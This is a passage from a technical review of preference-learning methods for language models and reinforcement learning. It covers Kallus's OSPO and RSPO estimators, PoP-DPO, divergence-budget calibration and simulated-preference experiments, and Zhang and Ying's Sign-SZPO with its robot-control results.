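Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) computes the Klein–Spady likelihood from the policy's index tᵢ for each comparison i and a regression estimate ĝ_θ of the win rate at each index value. Kallus recommends leaving comparison i out of the regression when estimating the win rate at tᵢ. A language model's indices change at every update, and recomputing all of them would be slow, so he runs the regression on a buffer of recent indices and labels.

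As with Ichimura's estimator, reversing the index leaves the fit unchanged, but here a reversed index would raise the probability of the worse responses. To check the sign, Kallus averages tᵢzᵢ over separate comparisons after training and reverses the index if the average is negative. This check needs little data when the learned index is close to a multiple of the true one. For a normally distributed index with standard deviation 1 and a logistic link, the average is about 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.02 for 1,000 comparisons.

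"Orthogonalised" refers to the effect of errors in the link. Let ζ be the size of the error in ĝ_θ, and let Γ measure how fast that error changes as the index moves away from the truth. Apart from constants and a term for the confidence level, Kallus bounds the error in the index by

(1 + Γ)ϱₙ + Γζ + ζ².

The first term is the error from choosing among many policies with n comparisons. The link error enters the bound only through products. If the win rate as a function of the index has two bounded derivatives and the developer uses a suitable local-polynomial regression, the products shrink at about n^(−3/5), faster than ϱₙ can. With plain kernel regression and only one derivative, they shrink at about n^(−1/3) and can be the slowest-shrinking part of the bound. Kallus's experiments use plain kernel regression.

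The size of ϱₙ depends on how rich the class of indices is. Suppose the logarithm of the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class grows like ε^(−p). For simple classes, p is 0 and ϱₙ is close to n^(−1/2). For p between 0 and 2, ϱₙ is n^(−1/(2+p)), so p = 1 gives n^(−1/3).

The bound also needs a stronger form of the identification condition, which requires that whenever some function of a candidate's index nearly reproduces the true index, some linear function of it does nearly as well. Kallus describes one kind of class that meets the exact version of this condition, in which all indices have the same continuous distribution over the data, apart from scale. Any increasing function that turns one such index into another must then multiply it by a constant. But a developer is unlikely to know the distribution of the true index in advance.

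### RSPO: ranking pairs of pairs

Ranking SPO (RSPO) chooses the policy whose index has the highest AUC, as maximum rank correlation does for a linear reward. Unlike OSPO, it needs no sign correction, because reversing the sign of an index with an AUC of 0.8 lowers the AUC to 0.2. Kallus proves that, near the maximum, the shortfall in AUC is at least proportional to the squared error in the index, so a policy with nearly the best AUC has nearly the right index.

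RSPO's error bound is close to n^(−1/2) for simple classes, like OSPO's, but can be much worse for rich ones. In Kallus's comparison, the bounds for a class with p = 2 are n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many comparisons for OSPO and 4,096 times as many for RSPO. RSPO may learn faster than this, because these are upper bounds and RSPO's comes from translating one measure of complexity into another, which raises p from 2 to 3.

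For neural networks, Kallus replaces the AUC with the logistic ranking loss described earlier. Let sᵢ be the policy's log-ratio for the winner of comparison i minus its log-ratio for the loser. DPO minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)). The pairs-of-pairs version, PoP-DPO, minimises

Σᵢ,ⱼ log(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ)).

A batch of B comparisons gives B² terms, but the networks score only the same 2B responses. Suppose s is 3 in one comparison and −1 in another. DPO's loss on the second is 1.31, because the policy has moved towards the loser. The term that combines the two comparisons is only 0.13, because the policy moved further towards the winner in the first comparison than towards the loser in the second.

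Because of this loss, PoP-DPO can still get the proportions of the reward wrong when the link isn't logistic. Kallus warns against applying RSPO's theorem to PoP-DPO. *Mind the Gap* proves that, for neural networks, surrogate losses such as DPO's can look perfect while the model ranks responses incorrectly, because the network can make score differences vanishingly small. The exact AUC is hard to optimise because it uses a step function, but a developer can still compute it on held-out comparisons.

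Similarly, the theorems for PSPO and OSPO apply only to the policy that maximises each objective over the whole class. Gradient descent on a non-convex objective may stop at a different policy, and Kallus says his results describe the statistics of the ideal procedures, not their computation.

### Meeting the divergence budget

Training gives an index whose scale is arbitrary. To set the scale, the developer chooses a temperature β, which for KL gives the policy

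π_β(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−1/β) · π_θ(y|x)^(1/β).

A large β keeps the policy near the reference, β = 1 returns the trained policy, and a smaller β moves the policy further from the reference than the trained policy is. The developer estimates the average divergence on held-out prompts, without labels, for different values of β and keeps the value that brings it closest to κ. Kallus shows that choosing β this way with m prompts adds an error of order √(log m/m) to the policy. The constant is larger when the index varies little between responses, because the divergence then changes little with β.

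The formula requires a sum over all possible responses, which is impossible for long text. Kallus's practical version mixes the two models' scores for each next token (a word or part of a word), with weight 1 − 1/β on the reference and 1/β on the trained policy. The result can differ from the exact policy. Suppose a response has two tokens, and both models choose the first token, a or b, with equal probability. After a, both models split evenly between two continuations. After b, the reference splits evenly but the trained policy gives one continuation 90%. With β = ½, the exact policy starts with b 62% of the time, because training raised the probability of one response starting with b from 25% to 45%. The token-level version starts with b only half the time, because its first-token calculation doesn't include the probabilities of later tokens. Kallus expects the approximation to work when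 the trained policy stays close to the reference.

Alternatively, the developer can restrict training to policies that already meet the budget. The final policy then needs no adjustment, but the developer has to estimate the divergence accurately for every candidate policy at once, which takes more prompts when the policy class is rich.

### Tests with simulated preferences

Kallus tested the learners in two experiments, and simulated the preferences in both so that he could vary the link while keeping the reward fixed. In the smaller one, each context is a list of 20 normally distributed numbers, and the policy chooses among 10 actions. The reward comes from a randomly generated network with the same architecture as the policies, so the optimal policy is one of the candidates by construction. Each run uses 1,000 comparisons, and he repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The link is

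F(u) = ½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)).

When s = 0, the link is logistic. A link of this form would arise if annotators added a bonus of s to whichever option came first, and the developer shuffled the order and ignored position. At the largest shift, s = 1.5, a gap of 1 gives a win rate of 56% and a gap of 2 gives 94%. Measured in log-odds, the second gap appears more than 11 times as large as the first, although it is only twice as large.

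At a budget of 0.2, all the methods did well with the logistic link. As the shift s grew, average reward fell for both DPO and PoP-DPO, though PoP-DPO's fell less at small shifts. OSPO did best at every shift, while PSPO's reward was lower but stayed roughly flat.

At s = 0 the link has the shape DPO assumes, so the link's shape can't explain OSPO's lead there. Scale may explain part of it. The true reward is 10 times the log-ratio of the network that generated it, and the link multiplies the reward by 4, so DPO has to learn log-ratios 40 times as large as that network's to match the win rates, while OSPO can fit them at any scale.

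The second experiment uses Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model briefly fine-tuned on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset, as the reference policy. Kallus sampled two responses of up to 128 tokens for each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A second model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, supplied the rewards, and he rescaled their differences to a standard deviation of 1 before drawing labels. Each method trained a small set of added weights. At a budget of 0.5, averaged over four replications, the methods performed similarly under the logistic link, but DPO's performance fell more than the others' as the link moved away from logistic. PoP-DPO was the most stable of the SPO methods. PSPO and OSPO, which had best resisted the wrong link in the smaller experiment, were noisier here.

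Kallus calls this experiment small and its results qualitative, and the details support that. Each run took 100 steps with four comparisons per step, so its gradient updates used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons. OSPO's buffer can hold 4,096 past comparisons but would have been less than a tenth full. With four comparisons in a batch, four of PoP-DPO's 16 terms pair a comparison with itself, and those terms are ordinary DPO with a doubled index. He evaluated each policy on 64 prompts from the set that supplied the training data.

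The link was also closer to logistic than in the smaller experiment, because he left out the factor of 4. At a shift of 1.5, the log-odds for a gap of 2 are 2.2 times those for a gap of 1, so this link is nearly a rescaled logistic function.

In both experiments, every label comes from the same link, though the tests on language models' own choices cast doubt on that assumption. The experiments therefore don't show how the learners behave when noise depends on the prompt or annotators disagree about the reward. They also don't show whether people's links differ enough from the logistic for DPO's worse results to matter in practice. In the Qwen3 experiment, the model that generated the labels also graded the results, so a higher score doesn't show that people would prefer the responses.

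### Sign-SZPO: asking which policy is better

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the link by collecting comparisons between policies during training. Their setting is general reinforcement learning, in which an agent produces a trajectory of states and actions and earns a total reward called the return. Let V(θ) be the average return of the policy with parameters θ. Each update has five steps:

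1. Draw a random direction v from a standard normal distribution, with one entry per parameter.
2. Form a second policy with parameters θ + μv, where μ is a small distance.
3. Sample N pairs of batches, each with D trajectories from the current policy and D from the second.
4. Ask annotators which batch in each pair has the higher average return, and take a majority vote over the N answers.
5. Move along v if the second policy wins the vote, and along −v if it loses.

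For small μ, the second policy is better exactly when v has a positive inner product with the gradient of V. If the vote is always right, the average step points along the gradient and has length √(2/π), or about 0.8. The typical length of v is √d for d parameters. The networks in Zhang and Ying's robot experiments have about 6,000 parameters, so v has a length of about 77, and almost all of each step is perpendicular to the gradient. These perpendicular movements average out over many updates, but they make the method slow when there are many parameters.

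The theory assumes a strictly increasing, symmetric and smooth link with a positive slope at zero, and an average return that varies smoothly with the parameters. For episodes of length H, with T updates and a well-chosen μ, the expected length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update is at most of order

√d · [√(H/T) + 1/(√F′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D],

ignoring logarithms. A small gradient means that the policy is near a stationary point, which need not be the best policy. The second term comes from errors in the vote, and is smaller when annotators notice small differences more reliably.

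The last term, ε_D, arises because the policy with the higher average return doesn't always win more comparisons. In an example from Zhang and Ying, one policy always earns 1. Another earns 2 with probability ε, and otherwise takes a gamble that pays 5 a fifth of the time and nothing the rest of the time. The second policy's average is 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 it is better on average, but it wins only 36% of single comparisons if annotators always choose the higher return, and 48% if they have logistic noise. More votes would only confirm the wrong answer. Larger batches help, because their averages lie closer to the policies' true averages, and ε_D shrinks at least as fast as H/√D. (With a linear link the problem disappears, because the average win rate then depends only on the average difference in return.)

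To halve every term in these rates, using the H/√D bound for the last, the developer needs 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many votes per update and 16 times as many trajectories per batch. This requires 64 times as many comparisons, and each is harder to judge. For text, an annotator would have to read a set of responses from each model and decide which set is better on average.

The experiments were much less demanding than the theory. Zhang and Ying trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, for 1,000 updates with N = 1 and D = 1, over 50 random seeds. They compared the method with a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training and with their earlier algorithm, ZPG, which perturbs the policy in the same way but inverts an assumed logistic link to estimate the size of the difference. The table gives the average return of the final policy under a logistic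 and a linear link.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG does slightly better than Sign-SZPO when ZPG's assumed link is right, and Sign-SZPO does better when that link is wrong. This comparison is informative because the two algorithms differ mainly in how they use the link. Online DPO does far worse even with the correct link, so its results reflect how well it suits robot control more than the effect of the link. Learning a reward model and then applying standard reinforcement learning does worse still. Drops in performance from one column to the next are harder to interpret, because the simulated annotators are also less sensitive to small differences under the linear link, whose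 slope at zero is a third lower on HalfCheetah.

Each comparison in these experiments also used 101 simulated annotators, so a run of 1,000 updates required 101,000 labels. On HalfCheetah with the linear link, when two returns differ by 100, one annotator picks the higher one 55% of the time, while a majority of 101 does so about 84% of the time. Zhang and Ying argue that this gives Sign-SZPO no unfair advantage, because the other methods could use the exact share of votes while Sign-SZPO used only the majority. The comparison between methods is therefore fair, but a developer would still have to pay for the labels.

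For language models, the dependence on the number of parameters, d, looks prohibitive. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. Its method also tries a random change, but keeps it only if the comparison favours it. If the objective varies along only k directions in parameter space, the paper's bounds depend on k instead of d. For one paraphrase-detection task, the paper lists k as 207 for a model with 355 million parameters.

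If annotators are right with probability at least ½ + p however close the options are, reaching a gradient of length ε takes on the order of k/(p²ε²) comparisons. If comparisons instead become less informative near ties, which is more realistic, the number is of order k²/ε⁴. This second result requires annotators to report a confidence that shrinks towards zero for close pairs, so it doesn't cover ordinary labels that record only the winner. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues tested their method in robot experiments, simulating the feedback with a logistic link plus mistakes and other human irrationalities, and found it competitive with the alternatives.

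### Fixed data or fresh comparisons

Kallus's learners can use an existing dataset and otherwise need only prompts, for calibration. However, the comparisons must cover the responses that the reference policy produces, and the class of policies must contain the optimum. If other models wrote the responses, the developer can reweight the comparisons, provided that those models have some chance of giving every response the reference policy can give. Sign-SZPO needs neither a reference policy nor a class that contains the best policy. But the developer must sample from two policies and wait for annotators before every update, and cannot reuse old labels, because each one applies to an earlier pair of policies.

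The two approaches also aim at different policies. Sign-SZPO maximises average reward without limiting divergence. Adding a KL penalty would be difficult, because the developer would have to weigh a known increase in divergence against a change in reward whose sign is known but whose size is not. A hard limit on divergence would be easier to add, for example by rejecting any step that would exceed it.

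Collecting fresh comparisons doesn't remove the need for a common link either. Suppose a developer applies Sign-SZPO to text by comparing one response from each policy to the same prompt. The new policy is better by 3 units on half the prompts and worse by 1 unit on the other half, so it is better by 1 unit on average. But the noise is eight times as large on the prompts where it is better. With logistic noise, the new policy wins 59% of comparisons on those prompts and 27% on the others, or 43% overall, so a majority vote sends the update in the wrong direction.
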